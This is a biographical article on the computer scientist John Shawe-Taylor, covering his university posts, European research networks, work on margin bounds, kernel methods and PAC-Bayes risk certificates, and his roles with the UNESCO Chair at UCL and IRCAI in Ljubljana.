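# John Shawe-Taylor: from learning theory to the UNESCO Chair in AI

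## Education, university posts and European research networks

John Shawe-Taylor (born 1953) is a British computer scientist and a professor at University College London (UCL). He works mainly on the theory of machine learning. He is known for mathematical explanations of why learning programs succeed on data they were not trained on, and for two textbooks he wrote with Nello Cristianini. According to Synced's *Humans Don’t Realize How Biased They Are Until AI Reproduces the Same* (2019), researchers in the 1990s did not think neural networks were reliable enough for practical use. They focused on kernel methods and support vector machines, and Shawe-Taylor was a leading contributor to both.

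According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO, John Shawe-Taylor has led the UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence at UCL, a team of researchers from across the university, since 2018. The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, Slovenia, lists him as its head on its *Team* page. He has a half-time post at the Jožef Stefan Institute, which houses the centre.

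In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of relying on a programmer to write it. For example, a program given ten thousand emails that people have sorted into spam and not spam searches for a rule that reproduces the sorting. This is easy, since the program could store all ten thousand answers, but sorting new emails correctly is harder. A learned rule's success on examples that were not used to learn it is called generalisation. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from a sample generalises to new data from the same source. A typical result relates the likely error on new data to the error on the sample, the number of examples, and the richness of the set of rules from which the program could choose.

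Web profiles are a poor guide to which posts Shawe-Taylor still holds. Orbicom's *Shawe-Taylor, John* (2022), a directory entry from a network of UNESCO chairs, still lists him as head of UCL's computer science department and coordinator of a European project that had ended by early 2008. The entry copies a short biography from his UCL web page. That biography must date from about 2006 or 2007, and conference organisers have kept copying it. The dates below come from several sources.

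| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| Professor from 1996, until 2003 | Royal Holloway, University of London |
| 2003 to 2006 | University of Southampton, leader of the ISIS research group |
| From July 2006 | UCL, director of the Centre for Computational Statistics and Machine Learning (still director in August 2019) |
| 2010 to 2019 | UCL, head of the Department of Computer Science |
| Since 2018 | UCL, holder of the UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence |
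| Current | IRCAI, Ljubljana, head |
| Current in June 2026 | Jožef Stefan Institute, Ljubljana, half-time researcher |

### From graph theory to computing

Shawe-Taylor trained as a pure mathematician. His doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway, *Regularity and transitivity in graphs* (1986), is about graph theory, not learning. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Some graphs, such as the one formed by the corners and edges of a cube, look the same from every point. Three lines lead from any corner of the cube to its neighbours. From each neighbour, two lines lead farther from the starting corner and one leads back. From each corner at distance two, one line leads farther away and two lead back. These counts form an intersection array, which exists only if they depend solely on the distance from the starting point. A graph is distance-regular if every point has the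 same array.

The thesis starts from a looser condition, in which every point has an array but the arrays may differ. Under this condition, either all the arrays are the same or the points split into two groups, with lines only between the groups and a single array for each group. Graphs of the second kind are called distance-biregular. A small example has two points, each with lines to the same three others. Most of the thesis studies these graphs. One result is a limit on a graph's diameter (the greatest distance between any two of its points) in terms of the length of its shortest cycle and the number of lines at each point.

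Sources give different years for Shawe-Taylor's doctorate. Royal Holloway's repository and his standard biography, for example in the Data Science Summer School's *Speaker Details* (2019), give 1986. Southampton's repository and another library record date the same thesis to 1985. Both dates would be right if he submitted the thesis late in 1985 and the university approved it in 1986, but no record shows whether this happened.

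Norman Biggs, a specialist in algebraic graph theory, is usually said to have supervised Shawe-Taylor's doctoral thesis, with the Slovenian graph theorist Tomaž Pisanski as second adviser, but the thesis records do not list a supervisor. Pisanski is the earliest known link between Shawe-Taylor and Ljubljana. Some accounts say Shawe-Taylor graduated from the University of Ljubljana, but no university record has been found to support this. His standard biography begins with the doctorate, so where he took his first degree remains unsettled. After the doctorate he took an MSc in the Foundations of Advanced Information Technology at Imperial College. It is unusual to take a master's degree after a doctorate, and this one marked his move from mathematics to computing.

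### Royal Holloway, Southampton and UCL

He became Professor of Computing Science in 1996, at Royal Holloway, judging by the address on an announcement he emailed to colleagues in February 1997. In 2003 he moved to Southampton to lead the ISIS group, and in July 2006 to UCL to direct the Centre for Computational Statistics and Machine Learning (CSML).

CSML existed because machine learning spanned more than one department. At UCL, statisticians, computer scientists and researchers at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, who study brains and learning machines together, all fit models to data. CSML linked the three groups, as UCL's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* explains. According to an earlier document, UCL's *Environment template (REF5)*, the computer science department had 11 groups, each with a single sub-discipline, and 8 centres, including CSML, that ran research programmes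 with staff from other departments and institutions. CSML also did applied work; it and a neighbouring group, Intelligent Systems, reported that 122 laboratories in 34 countries had downloaded PRoNTo, their software for applying machine learning to brain scans, since its release in 2012.

In June 2020 ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, selected CSML as one of its units. The original arrangement has ended, but the name is still in use. ELLIS now lists a Computational Statistics and Machine Learning Group within UCL's AI Centre, and UCL ELLIS's *Jump Trading/ELLIS CSML Seminar Series* draws on much the same departments as the original CSML.

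His time as head of computer science is usually dated from 2010 to 2019. Official documents neither confirm nor contradict these dates. In its submission to the 2014 research assessment, UCL praises the "current head of department" without giving a name, and Orbicom's entry lists the title without the years. The next firm date is September 2024, which Society's *University College London appoints new Head of Department, Computer Science* gives as Daniel Alexander's starting date.

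The department's growth is better documented. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research, panels grade each department's publications, impact outside academia and research environment, with four stars for world-leading work. For the 2014 exercise, UCL reported 33 recruits and a submission 61% larger than in the previous assessment. The new machine learning staff included Thore Graepel, jointly with Microsoft Research, and David Silver, who was also working with the AI company DeepMind. Shawe-Taylor was not responsible for all of this growth, because the comparison starts in 2008, before he became head of department. Still, the department reviewed its strategy in 2010 and planned ten new posts for 2011 to 2016. It went well past that number, partly because two whole research groups at other universities asked to move to UCL.

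REF's *View submission* page lists 61% of UCL's submission at four stars, 35% at three and 4% at two, which gives an average grade of 3.57. LSE, whose Systemic Risk Centre UCL co-hosted, reported the same average and said UCL came first in the country for computer science. Other departments came first on other measures. The University of Liverpool's *Computer Science Ranked Highly in REF2014* (2015) reports 97% of its work at three or four stars, against UCL's 96%, and Imperial College London's *DoC's research achieves outstanding REF results* reports the best rating for research environment among the 89 departments. UCL's lead owed less to its publications, 49% of which received four stars, than to impact (80%) and environment (85%). The common description of the department as the UK's highest ranked in 2014 is accurate only for the average grade.

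### NeuroCOLT and PASCAL

Shawe-Taylor had meanwhile been organising research across Europe since the 1990s. His first network was NeuroCOLT, short for Neural and Computational Learning Theory, a working group under ESPRIT, the European Community's programme for information technology research. In February 1997 he announced at least twelve new technical reports in an email whose recipients included Norman Biggs, by then at LSE. The reports' authors worked in Britain, France, Finland, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Belgium and Israel. Graham Brightwell and two colleagues in Lyon, for instance, examined when a neural network can compute a function with one hidden layer and when it needs two.

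CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists an ESPRIT working group run from Egham, where Royal Holloway is located. This is very probably the second NeuroCOLT project. Such groups were funded almost entirely for contact between researchers, and this grant covered workshops, short visits between sites, conference travel, yearly meetings and outside speakers. One workshop a year had to deal with industrial applications, and companies could attend.

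PASCAL (Pattern Analysis, Statistical Modelling and Computational Learning) was much larger. It began in December 2003 as a Network of Excellence, a type of European Union (EU) grant meant to unite scattered research groups. Its stated goal in CORDIS was a "Europe-wide Distributed Institute" that would develop principled methods of learning from data and use them to improve how people interact with machines through speech, vision, touch and brain signals. Southampton was the coordinator and there were 56 other participants, which together make up the 57 partners mentioned in his biography. Some were outside Europe, including participants in Canberra and several Israeli cities.

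Coordinating PASCAL meant getting people who seldom read each other's papers into joint projects. They included statisticians, learning theorists, optimisation specialists, and groups in computer vision, speech and language whose applications the theory was supposed to serve. According to the University of Helsinki's *Other projects* page, thirteen of the institutions were core sites. Shawe-Taylor shared the running of the network with others. LRI's *Pattern Analysis, statistical Modelling and Computational Learning*, a page from a partner laboratory near Paris, lists him as coordinator and Michèle Sebag as manager of the Challenge programme and a member of the steering committee. In a research challenge, organisers publish a task and a common set of data, and rival groups submit solutions for comparison.

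The EU then funded a successor, PASCAL2, which ran from March 2008 to February 2013, according to Idiap's *PASCAL2* page. It kept the first network's half-yearly themes, challenges and "pump-priming" (small grants to start new work), according to CORDIS. The organisers added an industrial club to move methods into companies and a scheme called Harvest, in which academic and industrial researchers worked closely together. They also opened membership to researchers whose institutions received none of the funding. Southampton remained the formal coordinator, although Shawe-Taylor had left in 2006. UCL, where he was principal investigator, handled the scientific coordination and put its share of the funding at £1.8 million.

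The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Chair on Artificial Intelligence at University College London* repeats a claim found in other profiles of Shawe-Taylor, that his coordination "influenced a generation of researchers" and promoted the uptake of machine learning in science and industry. The partners' own pages offer some support. LRI attributes the approval of PASCAL2 to the success of the first network, though LRI is hardly neutral, since one of its researchers helped to run both the network and its challenges. Helsinki's page lists 24 researchers in PASCAL from a single department. Four of them, Petri Myllymäki, Petri Kontkanen, Tomi Silander and Juho Rousu, had written or co-written reports for NeuroCOLT in 1997, and Myllymäki later became IRCAI's contact in Finland, according to another IRCAI team page. The networks did help to hold a research community together for many years. The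 claim about industry is much harder to establish, because machine learning also spread in countries that had no part in PASCAL, and no independent evaluation has come to light that separates the networks' effect from the general rise of the field.

One lasting connection is with Ljubljana, which had two participants in the first PASCAL. The Jožef Stefan Institute, Slovenia's largest research institute, was a partner in the second. Two of its departments developed VideoLectures.net, a website of recorded academic talks that includes Shawe-Taylor's own lectures, among them a session of almost two hours on kernel methods from 2024. His work with Slovenian colleagues continued after the networks ended. COBISS's *PhD John Stewart Shawe Taylor*, his entry in the Slovenian research register, links him to a project on learning topological representations under Primož Škraba from December 2016 to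 November 2018. From October 2023 to December 2025 he headed Slo2World, a project on open educational resources and AI. In June 2026 the register still listed him as half-time in the institute's artificial intelligence department, where the institute lists him as a researcher and project manager.

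## His work on why learning machines generalise

Shawe-Taylor wrote his first papers on learning with Martin Anthony and Norman Biggs, who was probably his thesis supervisor. ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists their *The Learnability of Formal Concepts* (1990) as the earliest of his 92 entries. Learning theory resembled his earlier field, graph theory, in that both involve a lot of counting. Learning theorists of the time counted the ways a set of rules could label a set of points. In 1995 Shawe-Taylor was still combining the two fields, in a paper with Carlos Domingo on the difficulty of learning certain classes of graphs.

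This counting leads to the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. Lines can divide three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but for any four points at least one of the sixteen labellings is impossible. For flat boundaries in a space of d dimensions, it is d + 1. If the rules could have fitted any labels, a good fit to the sample is no evidence that they will work on new data. In *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1993), Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs gave a more explicit proof that a finite VC dimension makes learning possible, and lowered the sample size needed for the guarantee by a factor of almost six.

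According to this theory, a learner needs more examples as the number of dimensions grows. In the early 1990s, Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs developed the support vector machine (SVM), which classified handwritten digits accurately in spaces of millions of dimensions after training on a few thousand examples. This did not contradict the theory, which gives the number of examples needed for the worst possible source of data, but there was no reason in the theory to expect it.

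### Margins

An SVM uses the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. Leaving as much room as possible on both sides seems sensible, but proving that it helps was difficult.

Vapnik already had a general remedy for sets of rules that are too rich, called structural risk minimisation. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, 1991) describes it as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data. The designer arranges the rules in nested sets, from simple to rich, and finds the best-fitting rule in each. The designer then chooses the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the richness of its set. The usual proof requires the nested sets to be fixed before the designer sees any data. Margins break this condition because the size of a boundary's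 margin depends on the training examples.

Shawe-Taylor closed this gap with Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Anthony by proving that the hierarchy may depend on the data, provided that the penalty allows for this. The guarantee is strong if the sample happens to be simple, for example because a wide gap separates the two classes, and weak but still valid otherwise. They presented the work at a conference in 1996 as *A Framework for Structural Risk Minimisation* and published the full version in 1998 as *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*.

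Suppose that n training examples lie within a distance R of the origin and that a boundary separates them with margin γ. Then, with high probability, the error on new data is at most R²/(γ²n), up to constants and logarithmic factors, whatever the number of dimensions.

A short argument shows why the number of dimensions does not matter. Suppose that k points lie within a distance R of the origin, and that boundaries through the origin can split them in every possible way, always leaving each point at least γ from the boundary. Label the points +1 or −1, multiply each point by its label and add up the results. Each point contributes at least γ in the direction perpendicular to the boundary that separates the two labels, so the sum has a length of at least kγ. But if the labels are random, the contributions tend to cancel, and the squared length of the sum is on average no more than kR². At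 least one labelling must therefore give a sum no longer than R√k. So kγ ≤ R√k, which means k ≤ R²/γ². With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, no more than 100 points can be split in every way, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or a billion.

Margin bounds explained how the error of an SVM depends on its margin, but the early ones were far too loose to predict the error of an actual SVM. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (Langford and Shawe-Taylor, 2002) gives the constants in earlier margin bounds as "1000 or unstated". With a constant of 1000 and R²/γ² = 100, a bound puts no limit on the error until there are more than 100,000 examples. The paper's own bounds have constants of 9 or 18 and also remove a squared logarithmic factor.

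The smallest margin is also a fragile measure, since a single stray example can reduce it to almost nothing. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1999) therefore worked with the spread of margins over the whole sample in *Further Results on the Margin Distribution*. Others took up the idea of hierarchies that depend on the data. For instance, Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002) extended VC theory in this direction in *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*.

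### Kernels and the two textbooks

SVMs use kernels to work in enormous spaces. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two examples in a richer space without constructing that space. The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of matching entries. For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the inner product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and its square is 25.

Each pair (a, b) can also be mapped to the triple (a², √2ab, b²), which gives (1, 2√2, 4) for x and (9, 3√2, 1) for z. The inner product of the triples is 9 + 12 + 4, which is again 25. Squaring the inner product of the original pairs therefore gives the inner product in three dimensions without computing the triples. A flat boundary in those three dimensions can correspond to a circle or an ellipse in the original plane.

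The computational saving grows quickly. A digit image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 numbers, and there are about 183 million different products of four of them. The fourth power of an ordinary inner product covers all of these at once. An SVM uses its examples only through inner products, both in training and in prediction, so it never has to calculate the individual products. The margin bound explains why the extra dimensions need not ruin generalisation, but it does not guarantee that a given kernel will produce a large margin, which depends on whether the kernel suits the problem.

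Kernels also work on data that are not lists of numbers. Shawe-Taylor helped develop string kernels, which compare two texts by the sequences of characters they share. In 2004 he and three colleagues, including the music researcher Gerhard Widmer, used string kernels to identify famous performers from their playing style.

Another extension deals with problems that have examples of only one class. A factory, for example, may have plenty of data from working machines and almost none from machines about to fail. Bernhard Schölkopf, John Platt, Shawe-Taylor, Alex Smola and Williamson presented a method for such problems in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), which followed a shorter conference paper of 1999. The method, now known as the one-class SVM, maps the examples into a kernel's feature space and finds the boundary that separates most of them from the origin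 by the widest margin. Anything that later falls on the origin's side counts as abnormal. The user sets a parameter ν, which limits the share of training examples that may fall on the wrong side, so ν = 0.05 allows at most 5%.

Shawe-Taylor and Nello Cristianini wrote two textbooks on kernel methods, *An Introduction to Support Vector Machines* (2000) and *Kernel Methods for Pattern Analysis* (2004), which Synced calls standard monographs. In a 2019 interview with Synced, Shawe-Taylor recalled that the books came out in "the winter of deep learning". He had started out in neural networks, and his publication list includes papers on them from 1991 and 1995. But he said that when the books came out, it seemed better to develop more principled methods first.

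He also argued that kernel methods "set the scene" for the return of deep learning, because they provided a framework from which researchers could move on to richer models. This is hard to test, and the more usual explanation is larger data sets and faster processors, which would have helped neural networks with or without kernels. The margin bound does not carry over directly to deep networks, because they learn their own features instead of using a space fixed in advance. Shawe-Taylor said in the same interview that theory still had to catch up with deep learning, and most of his own attempts to close the gap have used PAC-Bayes.

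### PAC-Bayes

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of sample, a rule's error on new data stays below a certain figure. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts with the simplest case, a choice among M rules using n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every rule exceeds its training error by no more than √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). For a million rules, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 1.2 percentage points. The term ln M accounts for searching among many rules, and it becomes infinite when there are infinitely many, as with the possible weights of a neural network.

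Bayesian statistics lets researchers treat some rules as more plausible than others. They start with a probability distribution over the rules, called the prior, and update it using the data. But their conclusions are only as good as the prior, whereas a PAC bound holds whatever the source of the data.

In *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997), Shawe-Taylor and Williamson combined the PAC and Bayesian approaches by applying the earlier work on data-dependent hierarchies to a Bayesian measure of confidence, the size of a ball of parameter settings that all fit the training data. David McAllester then proved the general theorems. Alquier mentions the 1997 paper first but credits McAllester with the first PAC-Bayes bounds. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) also traces the subject to Shawe-Taylor, or further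 back to Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, and credits McAllester with the name. Shawe-Taylor is therefore better described as a founder of the approach than as the author of its central theorem.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a tighter form of the bound in 2001, and Andreas Maurer improved it in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

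The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
- P is the prior, a distribution over rules chosen without looking at the n examples.
- Q is the posterior, the distribution over rules that results from training. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the learner is free to choose it after seeing the data, and Q need not come from Bayes's formula.
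- Training error and true error are averages over rules drawn at random from Q, on the sample and on new data respectively.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average of ln(Q/P) over rules drawn from Q.
- kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the same measure for two error rates. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they separate.

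If P gives equal weight to M rules and Q puts all its weight on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is exactly ln M, the same penalty as in the simple bound. The penalty is smaller if Q moves only part of the way from P towards a single rule.

Suppose that n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and the training error is 2%. If KL is 5,000, the bound on the true error is about 13.4%. It falls to about 4.4% if KL is 500, and to 2.3% if KL is 0 because training has not moved Q at all. The tightness of the bound therefore depends mostly on how close the prior is to the distribution that training produces.

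Langford and Shawe-Taylor used this approach to obtain their better margin bound. In a simplified version of the argument, let P be a bell-shaped cloud of possible boundary directions centred on zero, and let Q be the same cloud moved a distance μ in the direction the SVM has learned. Then KL is μ²/2 in any number of dimensions. If the margin is large, μ can be small, because random variations in the boundary will seldom push an example onto the wrong side. A distance of the order of R/γ is enough, apart from logarithmic factors, so R²/γ² appears again.

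### Risk certificates for neural networks

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy revived interest in PAC-Bayes in 2017, when they obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes guarantees for deep neural networks, meaning bounds on the error rate that were below 100%. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues made these guarantees much tighter in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). A risk certificate is the value of the bound for a particular trained network.

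In their networks, each weight has a mean and a spread instead of a single value, and each prediction uses a fresh random draw of all the weights. Training adjusts the means and spreads to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly. A count of mistakes changes in jumps, so it cannot guide gradual adjustment. Training therefore uses a smoother measure of error, and the researchers calculate the certificate for actual mistakes afterwards. They drew 150,000 networks from Q to estimate the training error. The certificates hold with 96.5% confidence.

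They tried two kinds of prior. One was centred on random weights. For the other, they trained an ordinary network on part of the training data, used it as the centre of P and calculated the certificate on the rest. Shawe-Taylor had worked on such learned priors for years, including in a 2012 paper with Emilio Parrado-Hernández and others. The tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. These are the results for one of the training objectives:

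| Data and network | Prior | Certified error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Random | 31.55% | 9.21% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Learned from 50% of the data | 2.79% | 2.02% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Random | 21.65% | 5.13% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Learned from 50% of the data | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned from 70% of the data | 18.06% | 14.63% |

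Dziugaite and Roy's best certificate for the same fully connected design had been 21%, for a predictor with a test error of 12%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also found that certificates could help to choose between models, since lower certificates correlated with lower test errors in more than 600 runs with different settings. They hoped for "self-certified learning", in which a program trains on all its data and still produces a reliable guarantee without a separate test set.

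The certificates are tight almost entirely because the priors are learned. The divergence for the convolutional network on MNIST is about 6,200 with a random prior. With a learned prior it is only about 3, so the second stage of training hardly changed the network. The network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final result.

*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) develops this point into a general criticism. Benjamin Guedj, a co-author, has also written papers on PAC-Bayes with Shawe-Taylor. The paper proves that, for most bounds of this type, the best possible certificate depends only on how the training error is distributed among rules drawn from the prior, so the network's structure matters only through its effect on that distribution. A good certificate therefore requires a prior that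 already gives enough weight to good rules.

The weight that a prior must give to accurate rules can be tiny and still hard to achieve. For one standard bound, a certificate of 1.5% on 60,000 examples needs a prior that gives at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its weight to rules with less than 1.65% error. Guessing the digits at random would achieve an error that low with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also compared the PAC-Bayes certificates with a much simpler method, which trains a network on the first part of the data, tests it on the rest and calculates a confidence limit for its error. The simpler method gave a better guarantee in 13 of 14 cases. For the convolutional network on MNIST, its limit was 1.20%, against 1.55% from PAC-Bayes. Their CIFAR-10 comparisons assume more held-out images than the original experiments had, but correcting this would change the limits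 only slightly.

Shawe-Taylor's later work accepts part of this criticism. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) leave out learned priors because, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, these amount to a more complicated way of splitting the data into training and test sets. They instead address the problem that the bound limits kl rather than the true error, and no exact formula converts one into the other. Earlier training methods used approximations that gave the wrong balance between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. The three researchers derive closer approximations and a way to calculate the direction of improvement from the original bound.

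In García-Pérez and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, one of the new approximations lowered the certificate for a fully connected network to 33.5%, from 42.5% in their rerun of the older method. But Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported 31.55% for a very similar network. When García-Pérez and colleagues also tuned the weight given to the divergence, the old and new methods all reached 31.5%, so the best certificate for this kind of network barely improved.

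On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, their best certificate bounded the error at about 74%, for a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters. A network with about 316,000 parameters did almost as well, at 76%. They call their bounds the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks on this dataset, but the 2020 work already had far tighter ones with learned priors. They got no useful guarantee for much deeper networks, with nine or more layers, and attribute this to the divergence, which grows with the number of parameters even if the network effectively uses only a few of them. They conclude that PAC-Bayes in its current state is "very unlikely" to explain why deep learning works so well.

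A more hopeful example came in 2022, when Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight guarantees for deep networks using a prior that did not depend on the data but favoured compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit the idea about compression, not PAC-Bayes. That seems fair, but PAC-Bayes did provide a test of the idea, because the bound could have been loose. Researchers can use PAC-Bayes to measure how much a proposed explanation is worth, even if the explanation has to come from elsewhere.

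All these guarantees, from the margin bound to the certificates, assume that new data come from the same source as the training data and that the examples are independent of one another. Real applications often break these assumptions. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of medical records, where people who live at high altitude have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level. A program trained on patients at sea level could have an excellent certificate and still misdiagnose patients in a mountain city.

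## The UNESCO Chair and the founding and running of IRCAI

Shawe-Taylor took on his first role with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, in 2018, while he was still head of computer science at UCL. Neither his Chair in London nor IRCAI in Ljubljana can make binding rules, and UNESCO does not pay the running costs of either.

### UNESCO Chairs and category 2 centres

A UNESCO Chair is a team at a university or research institute that works with UNESCO on an agreed project. An academic called the chairholder leads the team. The programme, which also includes networks of universities, covers some 900 institutions in more than 120 countries, according to UNESCO guidelines (2022). UNESCO gives the Chairs no financial support, but they can apply through their national commission for a grant from a separate UNESCO fund.

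The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *UNESCO Chairs & UNITWIN Networks 2025 Handbook for UK applicants* (2025) explains that the agreement for a UNESCO Chair is with the university, not the academic. It runs for four years at first. The university proposes a chairholder, UNESCO approves the choice, and the chairholder has to raise money for the work. The title helps a team find partners and connects it to UNESCO, but gives it no authority over governments.

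IRCAI is a category 2 centre, an institute that a member state sets up under UNESCO's auspices. Its terms are in Slovenia's ratification law, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov*, published in the official gazette, Uradni list, in 2020. IRCAI is legally separate from UNESCO, which accepts no liability for its actions. Slovenia must provide the premises, administrative staff and whatever else the centre needs to function. UNESCO may lend experts or staff.

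A governing board approves the centre's programmes, yearly plan and staffing. It has up to nine members, and only one represents UNESCO's Director-General. The others come from the Slovenian government, Slovenia's national commission for UNESCO, the Jožef Stefan Institute, two Slovenian universities and up to three other member states. UNESCO's main influence over the centre comes from the centre's use of the UNESCO name. UNESCO can also evaluate the centre at any time, and either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

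Under the agreement, IRCAI's tasks are research, training, policy support for governments and developing open tools for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states set in 2015 for 2030. IRCAI can therefore advise a ministry on an AI law, but the ministry is free to ignore the advice. *Top 100 2025*, an IRCAI press text (Orlic and Polajnar, 2026), calls the centre "a major AI arm for UNESCO", which suggests a closer legal tie than the agreement allows.

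### The Chair at UCL

The UK National Commission dates the Chair to 2018, but its UNESCO reference number in Orbicom's *UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) begins with 2019. UNESCO may have approved the Chair in one year and registered it in the next. The co-chair is María Pérez-Ortiz, first author of the 2020 paper on risk certificates. The Chair studies how AI can help achieve the SDGs, with research ranging from the analysis of fairness to uses in education, climate, agriculture and health. Shawe-Taylor and Pérez-Ortiz also led the development of an MSc in AI for Sustainable Development, which UCL's computer science department launched in October 2022.

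The team's work on education grew out of X5GON, an EU-funded project that began in 2017, before the Chair existed. Universities and other organisations publish large amounts of free teaching material, known as open educational resources, but it is scattered across many websites and languages. X5GON linked these collections so learners could search them together and get recommendations.

Recommending a lecture is harder than recommending a film, because a lecture that suits one person may be incomprehensible or boring to another. Sahan Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz, Emine Yilmaz and Shawe-Taylor addressed this problem with TrueLearn, a family of algorithms they presented in 2020. The software divides lectures into short fragments and uses their text to link each fragment to topics in Wikipedia. It estimates each learner's knowledge of each topic, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and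 updates both by Bayes's rule whenever the learner watches or abandons a fragment.

One version of TrueLearn also accounts for novelty. It uses an idea from TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating players of online games, which Thore Graepel helped design before he joined UCL. In TrueSkill, a draw is most likely between players of equal skill. This version of TrueLearn treats the learner and the fragment as players and predicts that the learner will keep watching if the two are well matched. Someone who knows basic algebra might therefore get a first lecture on matrices before one on quantum mechanics, and would not get another on basic algebra.

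The researchers tested the algorithms on viewing records from VideoLectures.net, the Slovenian lecture site, with promising results. But those records show only whether people kept watching. A learner can watch a whole lecture without understanding it, or stop early because one explanation was enough, so a successful prediction does not prove that anyone learned more.

Some of the work that profiles associate with the Chair was mainly by other people. The UK National Commission for UNESCO lists two UNESCO guides among the Chair's resources, one on AI and education for policy-makers and one on generative AI. Fengchun Miao of UNESCO and Wayne Holmes, a specialist in AI and education, were authors of both guides, but Shawe-Taylor was not an author of either. Holmes has since taken up a different chair, the UNESCO Chair on the Ethics of AI and Education, which marked its first anniversary in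 May 2026. The two chairs are easy to confuse because Holmes is also on IRCAI's team.

### The 2024 study of bias in language models

Shawe-Taylor co-wrote *Challenging systematic prejudices*, a study of bias against women and girls that UNESCO and IRCAI published in March 2024. It had about twenty authors, including Daniel van Niekerk, who was the first author, Pérez-Ortiz, Davor Orlić and Holmes. They examined OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. These are language models, programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing.

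To test for bias, the researchers measured whether the models associated men's and women's names with different kinds of words, such as those for careers and family life. They also had the models complete sentences about women, men and gay people, and assessed the results. Finally, they asked for stories about people of different sexes, sexualities and cultural backgrounds and compared the characters' occupations.

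Llama 2's stories put women in domestic roles four times as often as men. About 70% of its completions about gay people were negative, as were about 60% of GPT-2's. In stories about British and Zulu people, British men had varied jobs, including doctor and teacher, while 20% of the texts about Zulu women described them as domestic servants, cooks or housekeepers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, produced much less negative text.

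These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and much newer models have replaced all three. Later research suggests that open hostility was easier to remove than the underlying associations. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues published tests of eight models trained to avoid such bias. The models generally gave unprejudiced answers to direct questions about stereotypes. But in word-association tests they still linked science more strongly with men than with women, for example, and similar stereotypes affected their choices between people.

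### How Slovenia and UNESCO set up IRCAI

IRCAI began as a Slovenian government project. After Slovenia successfully hosted a world congress on open educational resources in September 2017, its education ministry proposed an AI centre. The early steps are described in the Council of the European Union's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* (2019), a note in which Slovenia asked other EU countries for their support, and in a conference paper by UNESCO (2019). *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana*, published by The Slovenia, covers the vote in the Slovenian parliament, and IRCAI (2020) gives the date of entry into force.

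| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Slovenia's education ministry adopts the proposal |
| November 2018 | UNESCO's leadership responds favourably and asks for more detail |
| January 2019 | A UNESCO technical mission assesses whether the plan is feasible |
| April 2019 | UNESCO's Executive Board recommends approval |
| 26 November 2019 | UNESCO's General Conference approves the centre unanimously |
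| 5 March 2020 | Slovenia and UNESCO sign the agreement in Paris |
| 9 July 2020 | The Slovenian parliament ratifies it by 81 votes to 0 |
| 1 October 2020 | The agreement enters into force |
| 29–30 March 2021 | IRCAI holds its launch event |

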